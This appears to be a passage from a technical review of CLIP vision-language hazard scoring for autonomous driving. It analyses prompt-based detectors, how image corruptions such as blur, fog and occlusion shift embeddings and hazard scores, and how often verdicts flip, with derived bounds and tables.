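Richards took the idea of scoring hazards with prompts partly from Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), who did have labels. Their paper, *Vision and Language*, used COOOL (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label), a set of about 200 dashcam videos of unexpected hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) released the set in *COOOL* for evaluation only. It has more than 100,000 annotations of vehicles and 40,000 of animals, and more than 10,000 of its annotated hazards are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels.

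The COOOL contest gave entrants a box around every object and asked them to pick out and name the dangerous one. Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), who came second among 32 teams, worked from these boxes in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*. Greer and colleagues' system gets only the whole frame, which is harder to work from, but it has the easier task of deciding whether the frame contains a hazard.

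They marked when each hazard came into view and when it became dangerous, for example when a dog on the pavement ran into the road. They sorted the videos into seven types of hazard. Since most COOOL footage contains a hazard, they added ordinary suburban, urban and highway driving until they had about 34,000 frames each of hazardous and ordinary driving.

The image encoder is ViT-L/14. Seven detectors each cover one type of hazard, using the difference between the CLIP scores for a hazard prompt and a negative prompt such as "normal driving scene". An eighth detector uses general prompts such as "a driving hazard on the road". Each detector has its own threshold, whereas Richards's score pools all the phrases and always uses a threshold of zero.

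Greer and colleagues measured success by temporal overlap. Positive overlap is the number of frames that are both flagged and truly hazardous, divided by the number that are either. Negative overlap is the same ratio for the frames without a hazard. They combine the two as

$$\text{Global}=1-\frac{\sqrt{(1-p)^2+(1-q)^2}}{\sqrt2},$$

where $p$ is the positive overlap and $q$ the negative. The result is 1 for a perfect detector.

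| Detector | Threshold | Positive overlap | Negative overlap | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 2.903 | 0.667 | 0.988 | 0.765 |
| Animal | 0.454 | 0.532 | 0.874 | 0.657 |
| General "hazard" | 0.315 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.572 |
| Construction | 5.759 | 0.381 | 0.989 | 0.563 |
| Pedestrian | 0.536 | 0.370 | 0.828 | 0.538 |
| Airborne or falling object | 2.214 | 0.256 | 0.951 | 0.473 |
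| Road debris | −0.871 | 0.230 | 0.898 | 0.451 |
| Emergency scene | 1.975 | 0.037 | 0.949 | 0.318 |

A detector that never raises an alarm has a positive overlap of 0 and a negative overlap of at most 1, so its global score can reach $1-1/\sqrt2=0.293$. The emergency-scene detector scores 0.318, barely above that baseline. A detector that rarely raises an alarm will also agree with most hazard-free frames, so the high negative overlaps are weak evidence for Greer and colleagues' suggestion that the model understands the absence of a hazard better than its presence.

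CLIP did best on low visibility, which is a property of the whole image. The videos in this category show dense fog, or smoke covering the windscreen. CLIP did second best on animals, perhaps because people photograph and caption them so often. Richards's list has no phrase for animals or for fog, which Richards treats as a corruption. It does have phrases for debris, emergency vehicles and construction, three of the five types on which CLIP did worst.

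### Three ways to combine the detectors

Greer and colleagues then combined the eight detectors into three systems. The first raises an alarm if any of the seven specific detectors fires. The second raises an alarm if any of the eight detectors fires, including the general one. The third raises an alarm only if the general detector and at least one specific detector fire on the same frame.

The published overlaps can be converted into more familiar rates. If $E$ is the share of all frames that a system gets wrong, the correctly flagged frames make up $Ep/(1-p)$ of the total and the correctly ignored ones $Eq/(1-q)$. The three shares add up to 1, which gives

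$$E=\frac{1}{1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With equal numbers of hazardous and ordinary frames, the rates in the third and fourth columns below follow.

| Rule | Global | Hazard frames flagged (derived) | Ordinary frames flagged (derived) | Hazard clips with an alarm | Ordinary clips without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General detector alone | 0.572 | 78% | 32% | not given | not given |
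| Any specific detector | 0.596 | 61% | 11% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Any of the eight | 0.571 | 83% | 37% | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| General and a specific one | 0.589 | 56% | 6% | 0.92 | 0.70 |

This conversion assumes that the overlaps were calculated from all frames pooled together, not averaged over videos. In any pooled set, the number of frames flagged by at least one of the eight detectors plus the number flagged by both the general detector and a specific one must equal the number flagged by the general detector plus the number flagged by any specific one. The derived rates satisfy this to within a tenth of a percentage point, which supports the assumption.

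The four systems have almost the same global score but behave very differently. One flags 37% of ordinary frames and another flags 6%. The general detector also performs better than Greer and colleagues describe. Its negative overlap of 0.556 implies a false-alarm rate of about a third, but they treat the overlap itself as the rate and conclude that the detector raises false alarms about half of the time.

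When whole clips are scored, one alarm anywhere in a hazard clip counts as a detection. The first two systems raise an alarm in 66% of ordinary clips, so they would detect many hazards by chance, and their scores of 0.96 and 0.99 mean little. The third is much more selective, with alarms in 92% of hazard clips, but it still raises them in 30% of ordinary ones. Greer and colleagues recommend the method as a conservative first screen rather than a standalone detector, which seems about right.

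Even these rates may overstate how well the detectors work. Greer and colleagues tuned the thresholds, in steps of 0.001, and chose the best wording on the same videos they report results for. Tuning one threshold per detector leaves limited room for overfitting, but 200 videos split seven ways is a small sample, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 34,000 frames hold far less information than 34,000 independent images would. The ordinary footage also comes from a different collection than the COOOL videos, which AlShami and colleagues call high-definition and Picek and colleagues call relatively low in quality. If the added footage looks cleaner or comes from a different kind of camera, the detectors may partly be separating two sources of video rather than hazard from no hazard.

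### How thin the margins are

The thresholds in the table apply to CLIP's output after it is multiplied by the logit scale. Greer and colleagues don't state the scale, but if it is the usual 100, the general detector's threshold of 0.315 is a difference of 0.00315 between two cosine similarities. When both similarities are around 0.25, this means the image's angles to the two phrases differ by less than a fifth of a degree. At that scale, the largest threshold, for construction, is a cosine difference of 0.058, and the threshold for road debris is −0.009.

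The scale does not matter for the probabilities. If the two phrases are the only options, a scaled difference of $m$ gives the hazard phrase a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The general detector fires when this probability reaches 58%. The construction detector needs 99.7%, presumably because ordinary roads already match its hazard phrase far better than its harmless phrase. The debris detector fires at 30%, when the harmless phrase is still the better match.

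This is a problem for any score that uses zero as the threshold for hazard. The score at which hazard begins depends on the pair of phrases, and across these eight detectors it varies by 0.066 in cosine similarity, about ten times the margin in the invented example above. Taking the maximum over several phrases makes the problem worse, because a phrase that matches every road fairly well can repeatedly score highest when no hazard is in view. Richards's sign changes are therefore real changes in the model's output, but there is no particular reason to treat zero as the boundary between safe and dangerous.

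An untuned cutoff between two classes can be far off. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-B/32 to sort 19,090 cropped pedestrians from the driving simulator CARLA into adults and children. With one phrase per class, the model recognised 98% of the children but only 6% of the adults, because the phrase for a child tended to score higher whoever was in the picture.

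### Sensitivity to wording

The best prompt pair that Greer and colleagues found for construction zones was "road work ahead" against "a road with nothing unusual", with a global score of 0.564. They also tried "construction zone" against "a clear lane with no hazard", which means nearly the same thing to a human reader. The score fell to 0.305, close to what a detector that never reports a hazard can get. They changed both phrases at once, so the test cannot show which change lowered the score, and they did not test wordings systematically.

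Richards's phrases, "a construction zone on the road" and "a clear lane ahead", are closer to the pair that failed. His score may still detect road works, because his other phrases also affect it and he may have used a different encoder. But the resemblance is a good reason to repeat his experiment with several phrasings before treating any one figure as a property of CLIP.

Averaging over phrasings helps somewhat. Gannamaneni and colleagues wrote several prompts per class, turned the similarities into probabilities for each prompt and then averaged them, which gives more weight to phrasings that fit the image well. Accuracy rose from 27% to 59% on adults and children, and from 67% to 71% on gender, but stayed at 17% on trouser colour. The model's predictions for trousers and shirts had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that they followed the dominant colour in the picture, whichever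 garment the phrase named. A hazard phrase such as "a cyclist in the lane" links an object to a place, much as a trouser phrase links a colour to a garment. It should match a cyclist in the lane better than a cyclist on the pavement beside an empty lane, but if CLIP fails to capture this link too, the two scenes may score about the same.

Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that CLIP is better at attributes that people tend to mention in captions. They also found human checks necessary. On real street images, they made the task easier by keeping only pedestrians whose bounding boxes covered at least 25,000 pixels, many times the area a person covers at a distance where a driver would want a warning.

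### What the score misses in a clean image

Greer and colleagues attribute the poor result on debris to the encoder's small input. In a frame 720 pixels high, a hazard of 50 by 50 pixels covers little more than one of ViT-L/14's 256 patches after resizing, and the rest show an ordinary road. Averaging prompts or moving the threshold cannot restore a detail that is missing from the embedding. Cropping the frame into overlapping tiles might preserve it, but the encoder would have to run many times per frame, and none of these studies tried it.

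Greer and colleagues think CLIP fails on emergency scenes for another reason. It processes each frame separately, and in frames where the flashing lights are off, an emergency vehicle looks like any other vehicle. They suggest comparing the phrase with a sequence of frames. Processing frames separately also affects the detection of hazards that consist of movement, such as a car drifting out of its lane.

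A third difficulty is that the video labels depend on an object's position. The dog that runs into the road is in view before it is a hazard. The label changes when the dog crosses the kerb, but the objects in the picture stay the same. If Yarin Gal's argument about captions is right, CLIP will be insensitive to this kind of change. The results can't confirm this, because Greer and colleagues don't report how many false alarms occur in the seconds after a hazard appears but before it becomes dangerous.

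A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the whole-image embedding lacks spatial detail that driving needs. Greer and colleagues added CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings to a model that plans a car's path from camera images and its recent motion. On Waymo's end-to-end driving data, the average error of the planned path rose by 42% over a three-second horizon and by 30% over a five-second horizon. Ratings based on human judgements of good driving fell from 7.34 to 6.79. They attribute these results to using a global description of the scene for a task that depends on where things are. Because they added both kinds of embedding together, the decline can't be attributed to CLIP alone, and a different way of feeding the embeddings into the model might have worked better.

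### Labelling whole scenes

CLIP does better when the answer fills the frame. Elhenawy, Ashqar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, used it on the Honda Scenes Dataset, 80 hours of video from the San Francisco Bay Area with labels for weather, road surface, type of road and places such as intersections, tunnels and zebra crossings. After fine-tuning, ViT-L/14 reached an average F1 score of 91.1%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases detected.)

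This CLIP result provides little evidence about hazard phrases because the system never compares an image with one. It embeds the frame, finds the five most similar training frames and takes a majority vote over their labels. The texts used for fine-tuning were also mostly strings of numbers that stood for the labels. Elhenawy and colleagues report that their system beats GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, but GPT-4o had no labelled examples to draw on. The average also weights common classes heavily, and all the models were much better at confirming that a feature was absent than at finding it when it was present.

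The smaller ViT-B/32 reached 90.5%, only 0.6 points less, although its patches have five times the area. Fine detail evidently matters little for deciding whether a road is wet or a car is in a tunnel. The smaller model's speed would be useful for a hazard score, since it processes roughly 150 to 200 frames per second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 30 to 60 for ViT-L/14. However, its accuracy here doesn't show that it would detect a piece of tyre on the road.

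Other papers use CLIP's phrases directly to sort driving images by condition. *AtteConDA* (2026), which generates synthetic driving images, assigns each image the most similar of five weather labels (clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy, foggy) and the most similar of three times of day. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) labels images in a similar way to find which conditions a test set lacks, and notes that the method depends on how the prompts are designed. *Clip4Retrofit* (2025) uses images from Bosch's test vehicles to train a small model to imitate CLIP, so that labelling can be done on board.

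These applications are meant to detect fog and darkness. An embedding that changes a lot when fog appears is useful for sorting images by weather, but it makes it harder to get the same hazard score in all weather. Both uses rely on the same frozen encoder, so the embedding can't be sensitive to fog for one and insensitive for the other. A well-chosen pair of phrases can, in principle, still make the score insensitive to the direction in which fog moves the embedding.

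### Similarity as a reward for learning to drive

CLIP scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a driving policy learns by trial and error in a simulator. Here the score defines what the policy learns to maximize, rather than triggering an alarm.

The simplest formula rewards similarity to one phrase. *CLIP-RLDrive* (2024) trains a car to cross an intersection without traffic lights. Its reward is the simulator's own reward plus 1.2 times the cosine similarity between the scene and a sentence describing what a human driver would do there. *DriveMind* (2025) describes several other formulas, including LORD, which penalises similarity to a description of something bad, and VLM-RM, which measures how far the image lies along the line from a neutral description to a desired one.

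*VLM-RL* (2024) uses a difference of two similarities, which makes it a close relative of the hazard score:

$$R=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\text{good})-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\text{bad}).$$

The good phrase is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the bad one is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". With one phrase in each set, $R$ is the hazard score times −½. The method limits $R$ to between −0.03 and 0, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by the maximum speed to get the car's target speed. The target therefore goes from zero to full speed over a range of only 0.06 in the difference between the two cosines, and a change of 0.006 in that difference shifts the target by a tenth of the maximum. Because the cosines are unscaled, they show how small CLIP's margins are without any assumption about the logit scale.

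The range also lies entirely on the side where the collision phrase matches better. Classifying scenes by sign would therefore label nearly every scene that the reward distinguishes as a crash, which is further evidence against treating zero as neutral. But the images are schematic views from above, and CLIP may treat them differently from photographs.

How well such rewards work depends heavily on the formula. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained eleven earlier methods in CARLA with cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, and tested them on ten routes. LORD, VLM-RM and two other CLIP rewards designed for robots completed none of the routes. Cars trained with these four rewards averaged less than 0.5 km/h and avoided most collisions by hardly moving. VLM-RL completed 40% of the routes. The paper's own method, which adds a second reward, completed 57%, with a standard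 deviation of 15 percentage points over three runs.

Huang and colleagues also removed all collision penalties to find out what the policies had learned from the phrases alone. Of the three methods they compared, VLM-RL then had the lowest rate of collisions with vehicles, but it hit the most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, an average of 608 during training. The figure was 556 for a hand-written reward that didn't use CLIP and 476 for the new method. They attribute VLM-RL's result to its fixed phrases, which mention only cars. This explanation is plausible, but the new method's count varied by 176 between runs, so its lead over the others is not secure.

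Their remedy is to fit the phrase to the scene. When an object detector finds a person, a bicycle or an animal in the camera image, a generative model writes a description of the risk, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead, and CLIP compares the image with that description. *Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly puts the car's speed range and route instruction into the phrases, because a single image does not show them, and compares only a few actions that make sense in the situation.

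Huang and colleagues use CLIP only during training, so a dirty lens or a dark road cannot disturb the CLIP reward while the car is driving. A car would have to compute a hazard score from its own camera, frame by frame, so these conditions can disturb that score.

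## How far the embedding moves and how far the hazard score moves

When fog, blur or a dirty lens alters a frame, CLIP gives the frame a different embedding, and the hazard score usually changes too. The two changes can differ greatly in size because the score depends on the direction the embedding moves as well as how far it moves. A long move in a direction that has little to do with hazards may change the score less than a short move in a direction closely related to them. Richards measured both changes on the same frames to find out how well one predicts the other.

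### Two measures of change

Let $u$ be the embedding of a clean frame $x$, and $u'$ the embedding of its corrupted version $x'$. Embedding drift $\Delta$ is the distance between the two embeddings, and margin drift $D$ is the absolute change in the hazard score $\Lambda$:

$$\Delta=\|u-u'\|_2,\qquad D=|\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(x')|.$$

Margin drift depends on the eleven phrases in Richards's score, whereas embedding drift is computed without any phrases and so has the same value whatever task the model is used for.

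Both embeddings have length 1, so $\Delta^2=2-2\,u\cdot u'$, and the drift $\Delta$ lies between 0 and 2. A cosine similarity of 0.92 between the clean and corrupted embeddings means a drift of 0.4, or an angle of 23 degrees. Cosine similarities can make a drift look smaller than it is, since even a similarity of 0.98 means a drift of 0.2, half the drift at 0.92.

Margin drift does not depend on the direction of the change or the position of the threshold. A fall in the score from 0.01 to −0.01 and a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 both give a margin drift of 0.02, but only the fall changes the verdict. These values are small because Richards, unlike Greer and colleagues, does not multiply the cosines by CLIP's logit scale.

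### How far common corruptions move an embedding

Richards plots the average drift at each severity for driving frames but does not tabulate it. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for ordinary photographs. It compares OpenAI's ViT-B/16 embeddings of clean and corrupted copies of ImageNet pictures. The noise, motion blur, JPEG compression and fog come from ImageNet-C. The paper adds two kinds of occlusion of its own, both covering from 2% of the picture at level 1 to 30% at level 5. The drifts below are calculated from the average cosine similarities, which slightly overstates the average drift.

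| Corruption | Cosine, level 1 | Drift, level 1 | Cosine, level 5 | Drift, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Motion blur | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Fog | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Occlusion, scattered | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Occlusion, large block | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

In every row, the embedding drifts more than half as far at the lowest corruption level as at the highest. Scattered occlusion moves the embedding further than a single block of the same total area, so dust on a lens may disturb CLIP more than a leaf covering the same area.

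Zhang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they conclude from these cosines that corruption largely preserves the embedding's direction. Adachi and colleagues' measurements on a different ViT-B/16 imply that two unrelated clean ImageNet pictures typically have a cosine of about 0.67, which is a distance of 0.81. Severe noise moves a picture further than that from its own clean copy. The comparison is rough because it mixes two sets of trained weights, but a cosine of 0.59 is clearly not close to 1 for CLIP image embeddings.

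The ranking of corruptions depends on the strength chosen for each. In *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) applied nine image changes to 13,312 web pictures and measured how far the ViT-B/32 embedding moved. Noise moved it the most by a wide margin, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect. But their noise had a standard deviation of 0.44 to 0.88, above the top level of ImageNet-C, and they varied brightness and contrast by at most 20%. The low-light corruption in Richards's study removes up to 80% of the brightness, so the small effect of brightness in their test is weak evidence about night driving.

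The size of the drift also only partly predicts the harm. Zhang and colleagues fed the embeddings to a classifier that scores each picture against 4,589 named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. The classifier gets 72% of clean pictures right. Three of their corruption settings give the same average cosine, 0.75, but accuracy is 33% in level-5 fog, 36% under level-3 Gaussian noise and 45% under level-5 scattered occlusion.

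The effect of a given drift also depends on which output is measured. With the mildest block occlusion, the highest-scoring concept changes in 47% of pictures, but the same classifier's accuracy falls by only four points. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found a similar mismatch in generative vision-language models, whose answers may stay the same while their internal representations move substantially.

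### Richards's experiment

Richards took 2,000 images from the BDD100K validation set and corrupted each with seven corruption families at five severities, which makes 70,000 altered frames. For every frame, he computed how far the embedding and the hazard score moved. Because he does not name his CLIP encoder, the dimension of the embeddings is unknown.

For each family, the table gives two correlations between embedding drift and margin drift, with their 95% intervals. Pearson's $r$ measures how well a straight line fits the points. Spearman's $\rho$ uses only the ranks, and is 1 if the frames fall in the same order on both measures. The last column is $r^2$, the share of the variation in margin drift that a straight line in embedding drift accounts for.

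| Corruption family | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r | Share accounted for (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.711 ± 0.027 | 0.618 ± 0.031 | 38% |
| Downsampling | 0.615 ± 0.035 | 0.572 ± 0.034 | 33% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.587 ± 0.038 | 0.563 ± 0.035 | 32% |
| Low light | 0.553 ± 0.037 | 0.524 ± 0.037 | 27% |
| Motion blur | 0.455 ± 0.042 | 0.451 ± 0.041 | 20% |
| Fog | 0.348 ± 0.044 | 0.360 ± 0.044 | 13% |
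| Occlusion | 0.266 ± 0.049 | 0.283 ± 0.047 | 8% |

Suppose we pick two frames at random from one corruption family and guess that the one with the larger embedding drift also has the larger margin drift. If the data are roughly bivariate normal, the guess will be right about 76% of the time for JPEG compression and 59% for occlusion, compared with 50% by chance. Even in the best case, embedding drift leaves much of the variation in margin drift unexplained.

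It is unclear whether each correlation combines all five severities. Combining them would produce some correlation even if the two drifts were unrelated among frames at the same severity, because both drifts grow with severity. The intervals are about the right width for 2,000 independent values per family, or slightly fewer, and too wide for 10,000. Richards may therefore have used one severity per frame or allowed for the similarity among the five versions of each frame.

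His row of averages gives $\rho=0.473$, but the mean of the seven values is 0.505. The interval in that row is only ±0.015, so 0.473 is probably a single correlation calculated over all the families together. A combined correlation would be lower than the mean if the same embedding drift goes with a large margin drift in some families and a small one in others.

A correlation does not measure how much the score changes for a given drift. Two families could both have a correlation of 1 even if a drift of 0.4 changes the score by 0.02 in one and 0.002 in the other. Richards examines the size of the effect separately by plotting both average drifts against severity. He finds that motion blur and occlusion change the score a lot for the distance they move the embedding, while JPEG compression moves the embedding substantially but affects decisions less. JPEG drift is therefore less harmful per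 unit, as well as easier to interpret.

### The cone

When Richards plots margin drift against embedding drift, the points fill a cone that opens to the right. Frames with little embedding drift all have little margin drift. Frames with a large embedding drift can have any margin drift from near zero up to a fairly clear upper edge, whose slope he estimates by eye at 0.05 to 0.07. The points for JPEG compression form a narrow, nearly straight band inside the cone. Those for motion blur and occlusion spread out vertically, so frames with the same embedding drift can have very different margin drifts.

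Richards is most concerned about frames that combine a small embedding drift with a large margin drift. They are common under motion blur and occlusion, and he attributes a large fraction of the verdict flips to them. He gives no cutoffs or counts for this group. The cone limits how large the margin drift in these frames can be. With a slope of 0.07, an embedding drift of 0.2 can come with a margin drift of at most 0.014, which can flip the verdict only if the clean score is within 0.014 of zero.

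He concludes from the plot that the embedding must move appreciably before the score can change much, and that this movement "constrains but does not determine" the instability of decisions. Only the "does not determine" part is an empirical finding, because the constraint follows from the definition of the score and would hold for any images, corruptions or phrases.

### Why a large score change requires drift

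Let $a$ be the embedding of the leading hazard phrase, the one that best matches the clean frame, and $b$ the embedding of the leading non-hazard phrase. Suppose at first that the same two phrases also lead on the corrupted frame. The two scores are then

$$\Lambda(x)=u\cdot a-u\cdot b=u\cdot(a-b),\qquad \Lambda(x')=u'\cdot(a-b),$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(x')=(u-u')\cdot(a-b).$$

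According to the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. Therefore

$$D\le\|a-b\|_2\,\|u-u'\|_2=L\,\Delta,$$

where $L$ is the distance between the two phrase embeddings. This is Richards's derivation. He estimates $L$ at 0.70 to 1.10 depending on the phrases, which corresponds to cosine similarities between the phrases of about 0.76 down to 0.40.

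Richards notes that corruption often changes the leading phrases, especially under blur, and says that the bound then no longer holds for certain. In fact it needs only a small adjustment. Let $a'$ and $b'$ be the leading phrases on the corrupted frame, and suppose that the score falls. The fall is

$$\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(x')=(u\cdot a-u\cdot b)-(u'\cdot a'-u'\cdot b').$$

Because $a'$ leads on the corrupted frame, $u'\cdot a'\ge u'\cdot a$. Because $b$ leads on the clean frame, $u\cdot b\ge u\cdot b'$. Both terms carry a minus sign, so replacing them with the smaller quantities can only increase the right-hand side:

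$$\Lambda(x)-\Lambda(x')\le(u\cdot a-u\cdot b')-(u'\cdot a-u'\cdot b')=(u-u')\cdot(a-b')\le\|a-b'\|_2\,\Delta.$$

If the score rises, the same argument with the two frames swapped gives $D\le\|a'-b\|_2\,\Delta$. The bound therefore always holds when $L$ is the distance between the hazard phrase that best matches the higher-scoring frame and the non-hazard phrase that best matches the lower-scoring one. The largest of the 30 distances between Richards's six hazard phrases and five non-hazard phrases works as $L$ for every frame.

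The invented cyclist frame from the previous section can be used to check the bound. On the clean frame, the highest hazard similarity is 0.252, for "a cyclist in the lane", and the highest normal similarity is 0.246, for "a normal driving scene", so the score is 0.006. Suppose that in a blurred copy the highest are 0.240, for "a stopped vehicle blocking traffic", and 0.250, for "a clear lane ahead". The score is now −0.010, and the margin drift is 0.016. The bound uses the cyclist and clear-lane phrases. Their similarities were 0.252 and 0.233 on the clean frame, a difference of 0.019. If they are 0.236 and 0.250 on the blurred one, the difference is −0.014. The difference has changed by 0.033, more than the score did, so a limit on its change also limits the change in the score.

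*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for ordinary CLIP classification. If the best class leads the second-best by a margin $\gamma$, the prediction cannot change unless the embedding moves by more than $\gamma/2$. For the hazard score, the verdict cannot change while the drift stays below $|\Lambda(x)|/L$. For a frame with a clean score of 0.02, that limit is between 0.018 and 0.029, depending on $L$. The mildest corruption in Zhang and colleagues' table causes a drift of about 0.42, so this guarantee has almost no practical value.

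The bound also applies to changes that should affect the hazard score. If a dog steps off the pavement into the road and the embedding barely moves, the score must stay almost the same, whichever phrases are used. Dahal and colleagues found that mirroring an image is among the changes that move the embedding least, although it moves everything on the left kerb to the right. Low embedding drift is therefore desirable only when the scene has not changed.

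### Why the bound is so loose

Suppose a corruption causes an embedding drift of 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.92. With $L$ between 0.70 and 1.10, the bound allows the score to change by 0.28 to 0.44. The upper edge of the cone Richards observed is only 0.020 to 0.028, so the bound is 10 to 22 times as high. The smaller changes still matter for decisions because, if the logit scale is 100, they are six to nine times the threshold of Greer and colleagues' general hazard detector.

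The bound is loose because it assumes the worst possible direction. If the leading phrases stay the same, the exact relation is

$$D=L\,\Delta\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the drift $u-u'$ and the phrase difference $a-b$. Only the part of the drift that lies along the phrase difference changes the score. The rest changes the similarity to both phrases by the same amount and cancels out. For instance, if fog lowers the match with "a cyclist in the lane" and with "a normal driving scene" by 0.03 each, the embedding has moved but the score has not.

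Dividing the slope of the cone's edge by $L$ gives the alignment $|\cos\theta|$ for the most affected frames. It lies between $0.05/1.10=0.045$ and $0.07/0.70=0.10$, which means angles of 84 to 87 degrees. Even in these frames, the drift is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the hazard phrase from the harmless one. (If the leading phrases change, the alignment can be somewhat higher, because the score then changes by less than the formula would suggest.)

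Almost any two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so an alignment this small is less remarkable than it sounds. Richards does not compare his result with chance, but his figures allow a rough comparison. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The standard deviation is 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/16 and 0.036 for the 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026). The edge of the cone is therefore only 1.0 to 2.3 standard deviations from zero with 512 dimensions, and 1.3 to 2.8 with 768.

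Among 70,000 independent random directions, four or five should have an alignment more than four standard deviations from zero, which means above 0.18 in magnitude with 512 dimensions or 0.14 with 768. The upper edge would then have a slope of at least 0.10, well above the 0.05 to 0.07 that Richards reports. Taken at face value, these figures imply that corruption changes the hazard score less than random movements of the same length would.

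That conclusion would be too strong, because the drifts are not independent random directions. Adachi and colleagues found that noise draws the embeddings of different images together, and *Mint* (2025) found the same effect across 15 corruption types. Drifts that do this must have something in common. If each of Richards's families mostly pushes the frames in one shared direction, his 70,000 drifts amount to a handful of independent directions, and chance would produce a largest alignment of about one to three standard deviations.

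CLIP's embeddings also do not fill the space evenly. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that images and texts occupy separate regions, and that the vector between the regions is perpendicular to the variation within each. A corruption moves an embedding within the image region, while the difference between two phrases lies within the text region. The directions in which noise or blur usually moves images may overlap little with the differences between driving phrases, and the amount of overlap cannot be determined from the dimension $d$.

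The comparison shows no sign that ordinary corruption is especially aligned with the hazard direction. An attacker would look for a pixel change that moves the embedding along $a-b$, and could produce a much larger score change from the same drift. The envelope of 0.05 to 0.07 therefore offers no protection against attacks. It is not guaranteed to hold for corruptions either, since Richards read it off a plot of seven corruption families, and a rare frame just above it could contain a pedestrian.

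### What a moderate correlation means

The relation $D=L\,\Delta\,|\cos\theta|$ also shows that a cone produces a correlation by itself. Suppose that the direction of the drift has nothing to do with hazards, so that $\cos\theta$ varies around zero like a normal variable and is independent of the drift's length, and that $L$ is constant. Longer drifts will still tend to change the score more. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the embedding drift divided by its mean, Pearson's correlation is

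$$r=\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;s}{\sqrt{1-2/\pi+s^2}}.$$

With $s=0.3$ this gives 0.36, the value Richards found for fog, and with $s=0.5$ it gives 0.51. The correlations for fog, occlusion and perhaps motion blur are therefore not evidence that embedding drift carries information about hazards beyond its length. Richards does not report $s$, so this comparison is approximate.

JPEG compression is harder to explain this way, because a correlation of 0.618 would require $s$ to be about 0.74, a very wide spread. A more natural explanation is that compression moves most frames in a similar direction relative to the phrases, so $\cos\theta$ is nearly constant and the score changes in proportion to the drift. This would also produce the narrow band in the scatter plot. The explanation is plausible because JPEG compression removes fine texture from every frame in much the same way, whereas the effect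 of a mask depends on whether it covers the sky or a cyclist.

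## Which corruptions hide hazards and which raise false alarms

A verdict flip occurs when a corruption changes the sign of the hazard score, so that "hazard" becomes "no hazard" or the reverse. If the clean score $\Lambda(x)$ and the corrupted score $\Lambda(x')$ have opposite signs, the margin drift is the sum of their distances from zero:

$$D=|\Lambda(x)|+|\Lambda(x')|\ \ge\ |\Lambda(x)|.$$

A verdict therefore flips only if the margin drifts by at least the clean score, so frames with clean scores near zero flip first. If blur lowered every score by 0.01, the invented cyclist frame, which scores 0.006, would change to "no hazard", while a frame that scores 0.02 would keep its verdict. The flip rate thus depends on both the corruption and the number of frames that start near zero, and the choice of phrases strongly affects that number.

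### Flips in each direction

Richards counted the verdicts that flipped on his corrupted BDD100K frames. The table below gives the flips as percentages of frames, and the last column shows the resulting change in the share of frames judged hazardous.

| Corruption family | All flips | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard | Net change in hazard verdicts (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2 | 20.1 | 4.2 | −15.9 |
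| Occlusion | 17.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 | +12.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2 | 13.5 | 2.7 | −10.8 |
| Low light | 15.4 | 12.0 | 3.4 | −8.6 |
| Fog | 10.8 | 5.1 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| JPEG compression | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.7 | −9.5 |
| Downsampling | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 | −2.3 |

Motion blur changes almost a quarter of the verdicts, and five out of six of these changes remove a hazard verdict. Gaussian blur, low light, JPEG compression and downsampling also remove more hazard verdicts than they add. Occlusion adds six hazard verdicts for every one it removes. Fog changes more than a tenth of the verdicts but adds about as many hazard verdicts as it removes, so comparing only the totals before and after fog would show almost no effect.

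The order of occlusion, Gaussian blur and low light in the middle of the ranking is uncertain because their rates are so close. If each figure comes from 2,000 frames, the 95% interval for a rate near 17% is about 1.7 percentage points either way. At the strengths Richards used, motion blur is clearly ahead and downsampling is clearly last.

### Shares of all frames

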